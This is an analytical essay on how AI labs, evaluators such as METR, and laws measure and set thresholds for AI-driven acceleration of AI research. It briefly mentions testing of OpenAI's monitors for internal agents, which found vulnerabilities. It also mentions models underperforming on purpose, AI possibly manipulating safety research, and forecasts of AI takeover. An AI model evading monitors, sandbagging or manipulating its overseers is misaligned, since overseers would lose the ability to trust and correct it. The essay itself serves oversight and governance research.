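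Evidence can reach decision makers without becoming public. Mowshowitz supports a proposal for the US Congress to subpoena Anthropic and read the full report. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. If two evaluators separately reached similar estimates, readers would have less reason to worry about one team's judgment, even if neither could publish its evidence. Their agreement would be less reassuring if both relied on the same records that Anthropic had selected.

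### Gaming the review itself

METR has acknowledged that its reviews depend on developers' cooperation. After its October 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report, it said that its practices would not hold up against a developer trying to game the review, and that it expected verification to become more important over time.

How METR conducted that review shows why. METR gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions its conclusions would depend on and asked the company to confirm them. It then asked for more detail in writing and in calls. METR says one of its questions was whether any employee had blown the whistle on the risk report or the work behind it. The questions were sensible, but a dishonest company could answer them falsely. METR also couldn't publish the checklist responses, so nobody else could check them for mistakes.

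The November assessment would have been harder to game. To make its research look slower, Anthropic would have had to keep the benchmark scores, compute figures and interview answers consistent with one another. Leaving out evidence would have been easier than inventing it, since the company could decline a request or fail to mention a useful dataset, and a visiting team might not notice.

There is no evidence that Anthropic did this, and METR's conclusions were less convenient for the company than its own public account. Anthropic's public report in August said the speed-up was below 2. METR calculated 1.97 from figures in the private version, which an outsider with only the public version couldn't have done.

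Companies can influence evaluators without deceiving them. METR needs companies to invite it back, and it acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access. One member of the November team had received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. Disclosure helps readers judge the risk, but the same few organisations will keep hiring from a small pool of specialists.

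Companies can also fix problems before the public sees them. An earlier version of METR's October 2025 review listed 17 minor issues and 6 significant ones, and the published version listed 9 and 3, after Anthropic addressed many of the original complaints. Those changes improved Anthropic's report but made the first draft's faults less visible. For the February risk report, METR published one review of the report as it stood and another that allowed for the changes METR expected. Only the first, which METR recommends people read, lists the miscounted survey response as an issue.

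The formal terms have improved. METR said in May that it wanted companies to be able to redact its publications but to have no general veto over them. In November it had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material. Because of that right, readers at least know the published evidence is incomplete.

### Access at other companies

METR has also piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, according to its website. Companies have given METR access to models at no charge. None of these four companies is known to have opened its research records for a study of acceleration, as Anthropic did.

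According to Bot Mutiny, METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitors its internal AI agents and found vulnerabilities. OpenAI said it had patched those that affected its working systems, but METR had not verified this. The exercise shows that OpenAI will let outsiders examine sensitive systems, but it did not estimate how fast the company's research is going.

The public has to rely on OpenAI's own figures for that. Zinner reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached its highest level in August 2026, in a series that starts in January 2025. OpenAI notes that its compute had also grown significantly. More compute lets researchers run more experiments even without help from AI, so an outsider can't tell from this series how much AI contributed.

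Even at Anthropic, access varies by project. In October, Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that METR researchers would get employee-level access for safety reviews. But Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems for the acceleration assessment.

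Voluntary access also makes companies hard to compare. Anthropic opened its records and received a widely reported estimate that its progress had doubled. A competitor that had sped up just as much but had given no outsiders access would not face similar coverage. If a high estimate leads to costly safeguards or political pressure, companies that expect one have the most reason to refuse access.

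## How safety thresholds read the indicators today

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a policy with a threshold for AI research automation, and each company decides for itself whether it has reached that threshold. The companies compare AI with human researchers, or the current pace of progress with an earlier one, and Anthropic also counts a pace it expects but has not yet seen. Benchmark scores serve as evidence but don't define any of the thresholds, and people inside each company have to judge what the scores imply.

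### How the companies define the threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since 8 July, gives two ways to cross. In one, Anthropic's models become able to replace all of its research scientists and research engineers, at no more than five times the cost. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has three conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities to improve at double the baseline rate.
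- It is plausible that automated research, rather than extra staff or compute, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.
- If the trend continues, it seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

A doubled rate means two years' worth of progress in one year. In Anthropic's example, training compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a baseline year, for a ninefold gain. At double the rate, the gain in one year would be 9 × 9, or 81-fold. If compute still tripled, better algorithms would have to supply the remaining factor of 27, which is three baseline years of algorithmic progress. With Redwood Research's labor exponent of 0.55, researchers would have to work about seven times as fast to achieve that.

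The baseline is harder to determine because Anthropic uses two, and the pace has to be double each. One is the rate it would now expect without significant help from AI. The other is the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.

METR's central estimates for October show how much the first baseline can matter. If Anthropic's pace had doubled and AI accounted for 80% of the increase, the company would have moved at 1.2 times its old pace without AI. A strict reading requires double that, or 2.4 times the old pace, so Anthropic would not yet have crossed the threshold. But the policy also requires AI's share of the doubling to be "substantial", and that condition would add little if AI had to double the pace by itself. It is therefore reasonable to read the policy more loosely, so that twice the old pace is enough.

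OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High level when its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. It reaches the Critical level when it can fully automate AI research. OpenAI gives two tests for the Critical level, which it labels leading and lagging. The leading test is whether the model is a superhuman research-scientist agent. The lagging test is whether it produces a generational improvement, such as the one from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months.

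That lagging test requires three months at five times the 2024 pace, or as much progress as fifteen months brought in 2024, before OpenAI could call the pace sustained. By Redwood Research's formula, if better methods supplied all of the extra progress, staff would have to work about 34 times as fast to reach that pace, compared with 5.3 times as fast to double the 2024 pace. OpenAI would probably reach the High level long before that.

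The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also has two levels. A model reaches the first when its use in AI development has made AI progress substantially faster than it was historically. It reaches the second when it could fully automate the work of any Google team trying to improve AI, at about the same total cost.

| Threshold | Anchor | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
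| Anthropic, replacement of staff | Equivalence to human staff | All its research scientists and engineers, at up to five times the cost |
| Anthropic, dramatic acceleration | Observed or expected rate of progress | The rate without significant help from AI |
| OpenAI, High | Equivalence to human staff | An engineer assistant for every researcher, relative to 2024 |
| OpenAI, Critical (leading) | Equivalence to human staff | Better than human research scientists |
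| OpenAI, Critical (lagging) | Observed rate of progress | A fifth of the time needed in 2024 |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Observed rate of progress | Historical rates |
| Google DeepMind, automation | Equivalence to human staff | Any Google team working to improve AI |

OpenAI's baseline is fixed, while Anthropic's can rise. Suppose a new training method made progress 1.5 times as fast for a few years, without any help from AI. Progress would then have to reach three times the old pace to cross Anthropic's threshold, because the faster pace would become the new baseline. This keeps ordinary technical advances from triggering the threshold. It also gives the company a reason to decide that AI contributed little to a past speed-up, since the next one would then have to be larger to count.

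### What became of test scores

Anthropic used to rely on test scores more directly. According to the change record on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026), the first version of the policy specified an autonomy test made of tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. In October 2024 the company stopped naming tests in advance and instead required itself to make a positive case that its models were far enough from the threshold. Anthropic argued that fixed tests could miss new risks or trigger too early, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand.

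The record since then partly supports this. The leading models' time horizons entered the two-to-eight-hour range during 2025, so such a trigger would probably have gone off that year, before the period in which METR thinks AI drove most of the acceleration. But anyone with access to the models could have checked that trigger, while the reliability of a positive case depends on the judgment of the people who make it.

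In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold then in force, but said that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every clearly more capable model, so that its precautions would not depend entirely on those assessments.

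Google DeepMind still gives test scores a formal role, but as an early warning rather than as the threshold itself. It sets an alert level below each threshold and more closely assesses any model that reaches that level. RE-Bench is among the tests it has used for research automation.

### Who decides, and what follows

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on a risk report. They then share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake and will elect a majority of the directors. The board and the trust have to approve the report only if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers would create the risk anyway.

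Crossing the threshold doesn't commit Anthropic to stop. The company says it will then:

- run ambitious research projects on security
- keep and analyse logs of all critical AI development, looking for suspicious behavior by people or AI systems
- assess its models' alignment systematically
- improve its internal testing until it finds more ways around its safeguards than outside bug hunters do
- publish risk reports on all this, with at least one outside reviewer

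Anthropic thinks the industry as a whole should go much further. A developer past this point should be able to argue convincingly that even a team backed by a leading state could not steal the model and cause a catastrophe with it, and that even the developer's chief executive could not misuse it. The evidence should meet very high standards, because AI systems may have done much of the research behind the safety case and could have manipulated it. But Anthropic does not promise to follow these recommendations on its own.

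Anthropic does promise to delay development in two situations. In the first, it has a highly capable model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that catastrophic risk is contained, and its own precautions fall short of theirs. A model counts as highly capable if it has crossed the research-automation threshold. Both promises therefore depend on that threshold and on knowledge of competitors, which Anthropic admits it will often lack. Few companies currently let outsiders measure their research.

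OpenAI attaches firmer consequences to its levels. It won't deploy a model at the High level until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the Critical level it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. A group of OpenAI leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership makes the final decision.

*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a critique of this policy, argues that OpenAI has never defined safeguards good enough for the Critical level. It also points out that, according to the system card (safety documentation) for GPT-5.5, outside organizations tested the model's biological and cyber capabilities and its tendency to underperform on purpose, but nobody outside OpenAI evaluated self-improvement. The critique says independent bodies should decide whether OpenAI has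 crossed the red line, because the company makes money by continuing.

METR partly filled that gap two months later, when it judged that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, but this judgment relied partly on scores OpenAI supplied.

Google DeepMind's framework calls for tighter security around a model that reaches one of its research-automation levels, with the stricter standard for full automation. It also calls for a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, before large-scale internal use of such a model. Google's own governance bodies decide whether the safety case is adequate.

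### How Anthropic's wording changed during 2026

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and then revised the research-automation threshold twice in five months. In February the test was whether AI could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers noticed that this could mean doubling either researchers' productivity or the pace of AI progress, and in April Anthropic said it meant the pace of progress.

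Anthropic described this as a clarification that did not significantly change the policy, but the two readings set very different thresholds. In the example where compute and algorithms contribute equally, doubling researchers' productivity would raise the overall pace only about 1.2 times. The fourfold gain in output that Anthropic's research staff had estimated in March would have crossed the threshold if it required doubling productivity, but not if it required doubling the overall pace.

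The July revision also clarified an ambiguous case. Suppose growth in compute slows, so that progress without AI would run at half its old pace, and AI brings it back up to the old pace. AI has doubled the rate relative to what it would have been, but observed progress has not accelerated. Anthropic decided that this would not count, because the threshold is meant to detect the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, and the trend may continue unchanged if other factors keep slowing progress as much as AI speeds it up.

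That is a reasonable definition of takeoff, but it makes the warning come later. In this example, AI would already be responsible for half of the company's progress. If compute growth then recovered, the pace would rise to about 1.5 times the old one, still below the threshold. Anthropic acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize" and suggests it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with lighter requirements.

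Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, calls the new wording harder to parse but fine. He objects more broadly to the habit of revising such policies, which were meant to settle in advance what a company would do if something happened. When a leading lab's model technically crosses a line in a way that looks harmless, he now expects the lab to change the line or find some other way to ignore it. He also expects labs to take precautions when a model is plainly dangerous but technically below the line. If he is right, the exact position of a threshold matters less than the judgment of the people applying it, and outsiders can't predict a company's behavior from the indicator.

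### The August report

Anthropic's August risk report was the first to apply the July wording. It covered the company's models as of 15 July, and Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) appeared on 14 August. The policy allows 30 days between the coverage date and publication, and Anthropic took about that long. The company reported signs of acceleration in automated research but was not slowing its development in general.

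The report also revealed an unreleased model, Model 2, on which two indicators gave quite different readings. It was only 1.5 points ahead of the other models on Anthropic's capabilities index, roughly a month of progress by Mowshowitz's estimate. It scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. Mowshowitz suspects that Anthropic built Model 2 for internal work and left out many general skills. If so, the index understates how useful the model is for research, and anyone relying on it alone would have missed most of the change.

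On the threshold, the public version reported a considerable speed-up from AI, but less than a doubling. It expressed fair confidence that AI had not caused the 2025 speed-up, but also the view that AI had been a key factor in sustaining the faster pace.

Anthropic expressed less certainty in the private version, which METR read. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures in the private report, METR calculated that one of the leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

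METR's complaint was justified, because a reader told only that the figure was below 2 could reasonably have imagined 1.3. And no one can measure this quantity well enough for the gap between 1.97 and 2 to mean much. With a standard error of 0.3, about what METR's interval for the capabilities index implies, and no other evidence, there would be about a 46% chance that the true value exceeded 2.

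The word "expect" in the policy further weakens the public statement. If Anthropic's pace was just under double and the company expected that pace to keep rising, it arguably expected a doubling, which would have been enough to meet the threshold.

METR concluded that the threshold had plausibly been crossed by 15 July, though most of the relevant researchers at METR and at Anthropic leaned toward thinking it had not. METR also agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, so the dispute was only about whether the warning should have been triggered.

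Anthropic did not have to invite this review. Its policy requires an outside review when a heavily redacted report covers a model that has crossed the threshold, or when the trust asks for one, and Mowshowitz says the trust had not asked. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed the threshold. If it wrongly decides that a model has not, it can skip the review most likely to correct the mistake, unless the trust requests one.

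### The filings

Anthropic was meanwhile preparing to sell shares to the public, and US law requires a company to describe its business risks to investors first. It filed *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October and amended it on 2 and 10 November. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares how the three versions treat acceleration.

In October Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration in its development "until after it has occurred". A week later it added that this had happened before. It also told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold in its safety policy.

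On 5 November METR published its findings that the pace had roughly doubled. The next day Cotra wrote that, based on her reading of them, Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold. On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had determined the threshold was met, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". It said it had not based the decision on what it had observed from current models, and it removed a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

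The filing's stated reason for relying on expectation is that much of the evidence "is derived from lagging indicators". By 10 November, almost four months had passed since the date when METR thought a crossing was plausible. At double the baseline pace, that is almost eight months of progress.

The determination is hard to check because outsiders can't judge the forecast behind the doubling that Anthropic expects. Zinner points out that the company did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. METR had seen forecasts for future models, but Anthropic's redactions prevented METR from publishing them.

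It is also unclear what the determination obliges Anthropic to do. One day before the amendment, the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 stated that Anthropic did not think this model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and that the model did not seem close to replacing all of the research staff. This is compatible with the determination, which is about the company's pace rather than a single model. But Anthropic's requirement for outside review applies to models that have crossed the threshold. If the company has crossed it by expectation and none of its current models has, a new risk report might not trigger that requirement. One of Anthropic's promises to delay development goes a little further, because it also covers a model that Anthropic will develop imminently.

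Anthropic told investors that it was still assessing the data and what meeting the threshold implied. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so the clearest public statement about a safety threshold came from a document written for investors. This may be because a company can be liable to shareholders if a registration statement omits something important, but faces no comparable penalty under a voluntary safety policy for reporting a value of 1.97 as below 2.

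### What the law asks for

The two main public rules require developers to report on their risks but do not set a threshold for the pace of AI research. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. These summaries could provide evidence about research automation, because a lab may never release its most advanced research models.

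But the act defines catastrophic risk by its results, such as more than 50 deaths or over a billion dollars of damage from a single incident involving, for example, a weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes control. The definition doesn't include a doubled pace of research. A developer could report the doubling as making such an incident more likely, but the act doesn't require it to track a time horizon, uplift or the slope of a capabilities index. The act also doesn't require an outside audit, though developers have to disclose how far outside evaluators were involved.

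The European Union's AI Act has a voluntary Code of Practice that developers of general-purpose models can follow to show they comply with the law. Developers that follow it are expected to report to the EU's AI Office and, with some exceptions, to have independent evaluators test their most advanced models. The European Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so. These evaluators examine models and the risks models pose, so they would not necessarily see the records of staff time, compute and unreleased models that METR used to study Anthropic's pace.

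OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May (OpenAI, 2026), explains how the company's practices fit the Californian and European rules, while keeping its older policy as the foundation. The framework sets risk tiers for cyber offense, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, but not for self-improvement, which has its own levels in the older policy. Anthropic likewise handles California's definition of catastrophic risk in separate compliance documents and describes the policy that contains its acceleration threshold as voluntary.

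Anthropic proposes a stronger arrangement, in which third parties would govern all the leading developers, decide which of them must make a case for the safety of their systems, and judge whether the case is good enough. National regulation could provide this, with countries agreeing on standards of evidence. Until then, standards bodies or auditors could review the arguments under voluntary schemes. Whoever reviews the arguments would still have to choose the indicators, because the proposal requires convincing arguments without specifying which measurements should support them.

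## The arguments for making one kind of indicator the trigger

Acting on a warning is worthwhile when the probability that the acceleration is real exceeds

F / (F + M)

where F is the cost of a false alarm and M is the cost of acting too late. If p is the probability of real acceleration, acting now carries an expected loss of (1 − p) × F, and waiting carries an expected loss of p × M. Waiting becomes the worse choice once p passes F/(F + M).

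If responding late is no worse than a false alarm, a company should act only when acceleration is more likely than not. If responding late is nine times as bad, a 10% chance of acceleration is enough to act on, and if it is 99 times as bad, a 1% chance is enough.

F depends on the action the indicator triggers. Inviting an outside review takes some staff time, while pausing a training run could make a company lose its lead. M should include only the harm that acting in time would prevent. If safeguards would avert a third of the harm, M is a third of the total harm, and a threshold that would be 10% if M included all the harm rises to 25%.

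Two people who agree about a chart can therefore still disagree about what to do, and some disputes about indicators are really disputes about M. Someone who puts the chance of acceleration at 5% but thinks acting late would be 99 times as bad as a false alarm should act. Someone who puts it at 40% and thinks the two errors would be equally bad should wait.

### How early the trigger has to be

An indicator keeps rising while evaluators report it and a company responds, so the trigger has to be lower than the level the company wants to avoid. If the indicator doubles every d days, and reporting plus response takes r days, then

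trigger = level to avoid × 2^(−r/d)

With a doubling time of 105 days and a delay of 210 days, the indicator doubles twice before the response is complete, so the trigger must be a quarter of the level to avoid. A company that wants safeguards in place before models can do tasks that take a person a working month, or 160 hours, would have to act at 40 hours. The best models had reportedly reached about that point by November 2026, so the company would have to start now.

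The 210 days are an assumption. They allow twelve weeks for measurement and publication, about what METR needed at Anthropic, and eighteen weeks for the response. Eighteen weeks could easily be too short if the response includes new security systems or laws.

The 105 days are a round figure for the doubling time of METR's time horizon. They fall between METR's January 2026 estimates of 89 days for models released since 2024 and 131 days for models released since 2023. Using the 3.6 months (about 110 days) that Faisal reported in November would move the trigger from 25% to 27%. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found a wider range across other kinds of task, with doubling times of two to six months for software, science questions, mathematics contests and competitive programming.

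| Doubling time | Basis | Trigger with a 140-day delay | With 210 days | With 365 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | Fast end of METR's range across domains | 20% | 9% | 1.5% |
| 89 days | METR's estimate for models since 2024 | 34% | 19% | 6% |
| 105 days | Round figure | 40% | 25% | 9% |
| 110 days | Report from November 2026 | 41% | 27% | 10% |
| 180 days | Slow end of METR's range across domains | 58% | 45% | 25% |
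| 210 days | Long-run trend to 2025 | 63% | 50% | 30% |

All three delays include eighteen weeks for the response. The shortest allows two weeks to report a result, which is realistic for a benchmark. The longest allows about eight months, a realistic time for a measure that needs several readings to show a change of pace.

How low the trigger must be set depends on the doubling time during the response, which acceleration would shorten. If the doubling time fell by half as soon as the trigger went off, 210 days would contain four doublings, and the trigger should have been set at a sixteenth of the level to avoid.

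Measurement errors also use up the margin. ErnestScribbler found that allowing for people's failed attempts at METR's tasks raises the models' time horizons by 28% to 47%. If that correction is right, the published figures understate models' progress by five to eight weeks. The same analysis considers a systematic error by a factor of 2.3, which would amount to about four months in either direction.

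### Benchmarks as the anchor

In spring 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd argued in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that an upward curve in benchmark results "would be the clearest signal of an acceleration". He was looking for evidence rather than proposing a rule, and he also watched revenue, staff productivity and the price of compute. But his reasons for favoring METR's time horizon also support using it as a trigger. It focuses on the programming and research tasks that would start a feedback loop, and its long record let him compare the latest model with earlier ones.

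Evaluators can give the same tasks to every company's models and get results within weeks, and outsiders can repeat the test on any public model. A trigger with a fixed pass mark also leaves a company less room to argue about what its staff meant or what caused a trend.

One objection is that outsiders can't test unreleased models, which were part of the evidence for the faster pace at Anthropic. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who says companies run their AI with something like 10,000 times as much compute as ordinary users have. A public test could therefore understate what a company can do even with a model it has released.

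A rule could deal with this by requiring companies to test each model when most staff get access to it, which is the date METR used for Anthropic's internal models. But if the company runs the test, outsiders can no longer check the score, and that check was one of the main reasons to prefer a benchmark. To check it, outside evaluators would need access to the unreleased models, which METR did not have at Anthropic.

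Developers can also raise a score with effort that helps only on the test. This makes a false alarm more likely, so the objection is stronger when F is large.

### The scale problem

Lewis (2026) raises a more basic objection in *General capability*, arguing that AI capability has no interval scale, meaning a scale on which every step represents the same gain. Celsius is an interval scale because each degree is the same amount of warming, but scores on a mathematics test don't work this way. Someone who gets six questions out of ten right is probably better at mathematics than someone who gets four, but it would be absurd to call them 50% better. Lewis thinks benchmarks can usually rank models but can't show how far apart they are.

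METR's time horizon estimate was 5.3 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. If each hour represented an equal gain in ability, that single release would have been a bigger advance than all earlier progress in AI. The advance looks ordinary when measured in doublings, but the data don't show that doublings are the right unit.

Capabilities indexes have their own units, but these depend on which curve the analyst chooses, as they did in METR's estimates for Anthropic. Lewis considers this a fairly minor fault because another curve would give much the same broad picture.

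Lewis is more worried about how people choose benchmarks. Designers look for tasks that separate the current best models, so the tests change along with the models. If new benchmarks respond to a narrower range of ability than old ones, a small gain in ability produces a large gain in score. He suggests that the 2024 acceleration seen in both Epoch AI's index and METR's time horizon could be a shared measurement artifact. In that case, their agreement would be much weaker evidence than it seems.

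A trigger based on a level can survive this criticism because it depends only on how models rank. If the rule is to act once a model succeeds at 40-hour tasks half the time, it doesn't matter whether going from 20 hours to 40 was harder than going from 10 to 20. A trigger based on a doubled rate works only if equal steps on the scale represent equal progress. Lewis's argument is therefore a bigger problem for Anthropic's acceleration threshold than for a fixed test, even though people often describe the threshold as the better measure of real progress.

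The safety margin depends on the indicator continuing to double at about the same pace until the response is complete. This requires more than ranking the models correctly but less than measuring ability on a true scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, gives a reason for caution. He reanalysed METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time people take. He found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

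The leading models crossed that easy stretch between 2023 and early 2025, so a doubling time estimated over those years could be too short. A rough check is to measure growth only after that stretch. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of one hour in February 2025, and growth to about 40 hours by November 2026 implies a doubling every 120 days. With a 210-day delay, the trigger would then be 30% of the level to avoid instead of 25%. The uneven scale therefore hardly changes the margin at present, though much longer tasks could contain another easy stretch or a very hard one.

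### Field measures as the anchor

If the concern is faster research, it seems natural to measure research. Chan and colleagues object to benchmarks because they saturate and don't show how much work companies have automated. Naam goes further, arguing that forecasters had to rely on benchmarks when they had no data from real work, but that OpenAI and Google have now published some and it's time to become "AI empiricists".

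The gap he finds is large enough to matter for the choice of anchor. By his reconstruction, the best models should have had a time horizon of 26.7 hours on 1 September 2026. That is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate from its own work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes).

A benchmark trigger could still work if the gap between success on the benchmark and success on real work were constant, because a rule could correct for it. Naam's comparison of the same models, for example, gave a 33-fold gap with OpenAI's data. That is about five doublings, so at 105 days each, success on real work would follow success on the benchmark by about seventeen months. But Naam finds that the gap has been growing. If that continues, no fixed correction will work, and a benchmark trigger could go off years before the event.

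Witkin reaches a similar conclusion from METR's own tasks. METR scored its tasks by how closely they resembled messy real work, and no model in the original study succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. He thinks people should abandon the graph and look for better information. One reader replied that the graph clearly contains some signal, and that critics should predict exactly where it will fail to generalize. The reader's approach is more useful for a trigger because the decision rule can use weak evidence if M is large enough.

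OpenAI has shown that a company can publish a lot of field data. In September, its *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that OpenAI researchers were contributing code faster, running more experiments and giving agents harder tasks. OpenAI cautioned that overall progress would probably not keep up with these measures. The November instalment also covered the cost of agents relative to human labor and how researchers spend their time. It ended with OpenAI's capabilities index, so even this set of field measures relies on benchmarks to show whether the models got better.

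The data are also open to interpretation. OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern" able to do well-defined tasks, including some that take a skilled researcher a few days. Naam used the company's data to argue that its models were reliable only on tasks of several minutes. Both claims could be true, because a system can complete some long tasks without doing so reliably. A trigger set at "tasks of a few days" might therefore have gone off in September or not at all, depending on the success rate it required.

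The best objection to field measures is that they leave the decision with the company. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's February case relied substantially on nonpublic evidence, including internal tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration.

Anthropic's next staff survey shows that whether a survey sets off a trigger can depend on who handles the answers. Todd reports that one of 18 researchers thought Claude Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its scaffold. Nobody had thought this possible for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic suspected that the numbers would fall if it followed up with the respondents. A rule that triggered on a single "yes" would have gone off in spring 2026, but might well not have if the company had been allowed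 to follow up first.

Defenders of field measures can reply that the company doesn't have to control them. A regulator could fix the questions in advance and have someone else ask them. Chan and colleagues suggest sharing sensitive metrics only with governments or outside auditors, while Naam would rather have companies compete to publish the most. Either approach would help, but publication alone still lets each company choose its measures, and auditors can check only the records they see.

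Revenue is an alternative that Todd calls the hardest measure to game, because customers have to pay. He found that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annualized rate of 8-fold in early 2026.

This apparent acceleration could occur even if no company's growth sped up. Todd points out that OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. When two companies grow at different steady rates, their combined revenue grows faster each year because the faster-growing company makes up more of the total. For example, if one company has 80% of revenue and grows 3.5-fold a year while the other grows tenfold, their total grows 4.8-fold in the first year and 6.2-fold in the second. Revenue also depends on what customers want, which may have little to do with how quickly a lab's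 research is progressing.

### Forecasts as the anchor

By the time anyone observes a doubled pace, it may be too late to respond. Cotra argues that acceleration could compound, and that a naive extrapolation then implies superintelligence within a year. METR published its finding about Anthropic thirteen months after the faster period began. If the naive extrapolation were right, another assessment with the same delay would be published after superintelligence had already been developed.

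Anthropic's policy allows for this by counting expected as well as observed progress. In its first filings, the company told investors only that it might soon meet the threshold, but in its amendment of 10 November it declared the threshold met based on expected progress. Others want much stronger action based on forecasts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. Christiano wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. If the event is a takeover, M is so large that even a small probability passes the test.

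Outsiders can't check a forecast if they can't see what went into it. Anthropic could have declared its threshold met for good reasons, out of excessive caution, or to impress investors, and nobody outside could tell which. A company that wanted to avoid its threshold could be just as vague about why it expected no acceleration.

Open forecasts can fail too. Greenblatt's forecast of a 1.15- to 1.3-fold speed-up for 2026 would not have triggered a rule requiring a doubling. In the spring, Todd thought Mythos Preview's jump was probably a fluke or the result of an unusually large training run, and he estimated that AI was speeding up overall progress by only about 1.2 times. He cautioned that it was too early to know, but anyone who waited for a confident forecast from well-informed outsiders would have waited past METR's date for a plausible crossing.

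A company could make its forecasts easier to check, without publishing its methods, by giving an auditor dated predictions for its next models' scores, staff uplift and compute use. The auditor could later publish how accurate they were. The first forecast would still be unverified, but people could use the record of earlier forecasts to judge the third or fourth. Outsiders can also forecast from field data that companies have already published. Mowshowitz quotes a later estimate by Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's data on its own research and projected that Claude would lead that research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Anyone can repeat that calculation and dispute its assumptions.

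A benchmark trigger with a safety margin also depends on a forecast that the trend will continue for another 210 days. But the rule's writers make that forecast in advance, using public numbers, so others can correct the doubling time before anything depends on it.

### How costs and speed change the choice

Stronger evidence takes longer to collect, and how strong the evidence must be to justify acting depends on M. Suppose people initially think there is a 5% chance that acceleration is real. The table shows how many times more likely a signal must be with real acceleration than without it to justify acting.

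| Cost of lateness (M) | Probability needed to act | Signal must be likelier by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to F | 50% | 19 |
| 4 times F | 20% | about 5 |
| 9 times F | 10% | about 2 |
| 99 times F | 1% | no signal needed |

A jump in benchmark scores might be three times as likely when acceleration is real as when it isn't, because new training methods and test-specific effort can also produce a jump. That would justify acting if acting late does nine times as much harm as a false alarm, but not if it does four times as much. A thorough investigation inside a company might produce evidence that is 20 times as likely when acceleration is real, which would be enough for every row. In the last row, the initial estimate of 5% already exceeds the 1% needed, so a forecast alone is enough. These factors are illustrative, because there have been too few accelerations to measure them.

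The speed of progress limits how long people can wait for better evidence. Let m be the cost of each month of delay if the acceleration is real. Waiting t months for evidence that will settle the question is worthwhile only if

p × m × t < (1 − p) × F

If p is 30% and each month of delay does half as much harm as a false alarm, the longest worthwhile wait is about 4.7 months. That is long enough for a twelve-week investigation but not for a year of index scores. If each month does a tenth as much harm as a false alarm, waiting almost two years is reasonable, and field measures become much more attractive. Faster progress raises m because more happens in each month. Doubling m halves the longest worthwhile wait.

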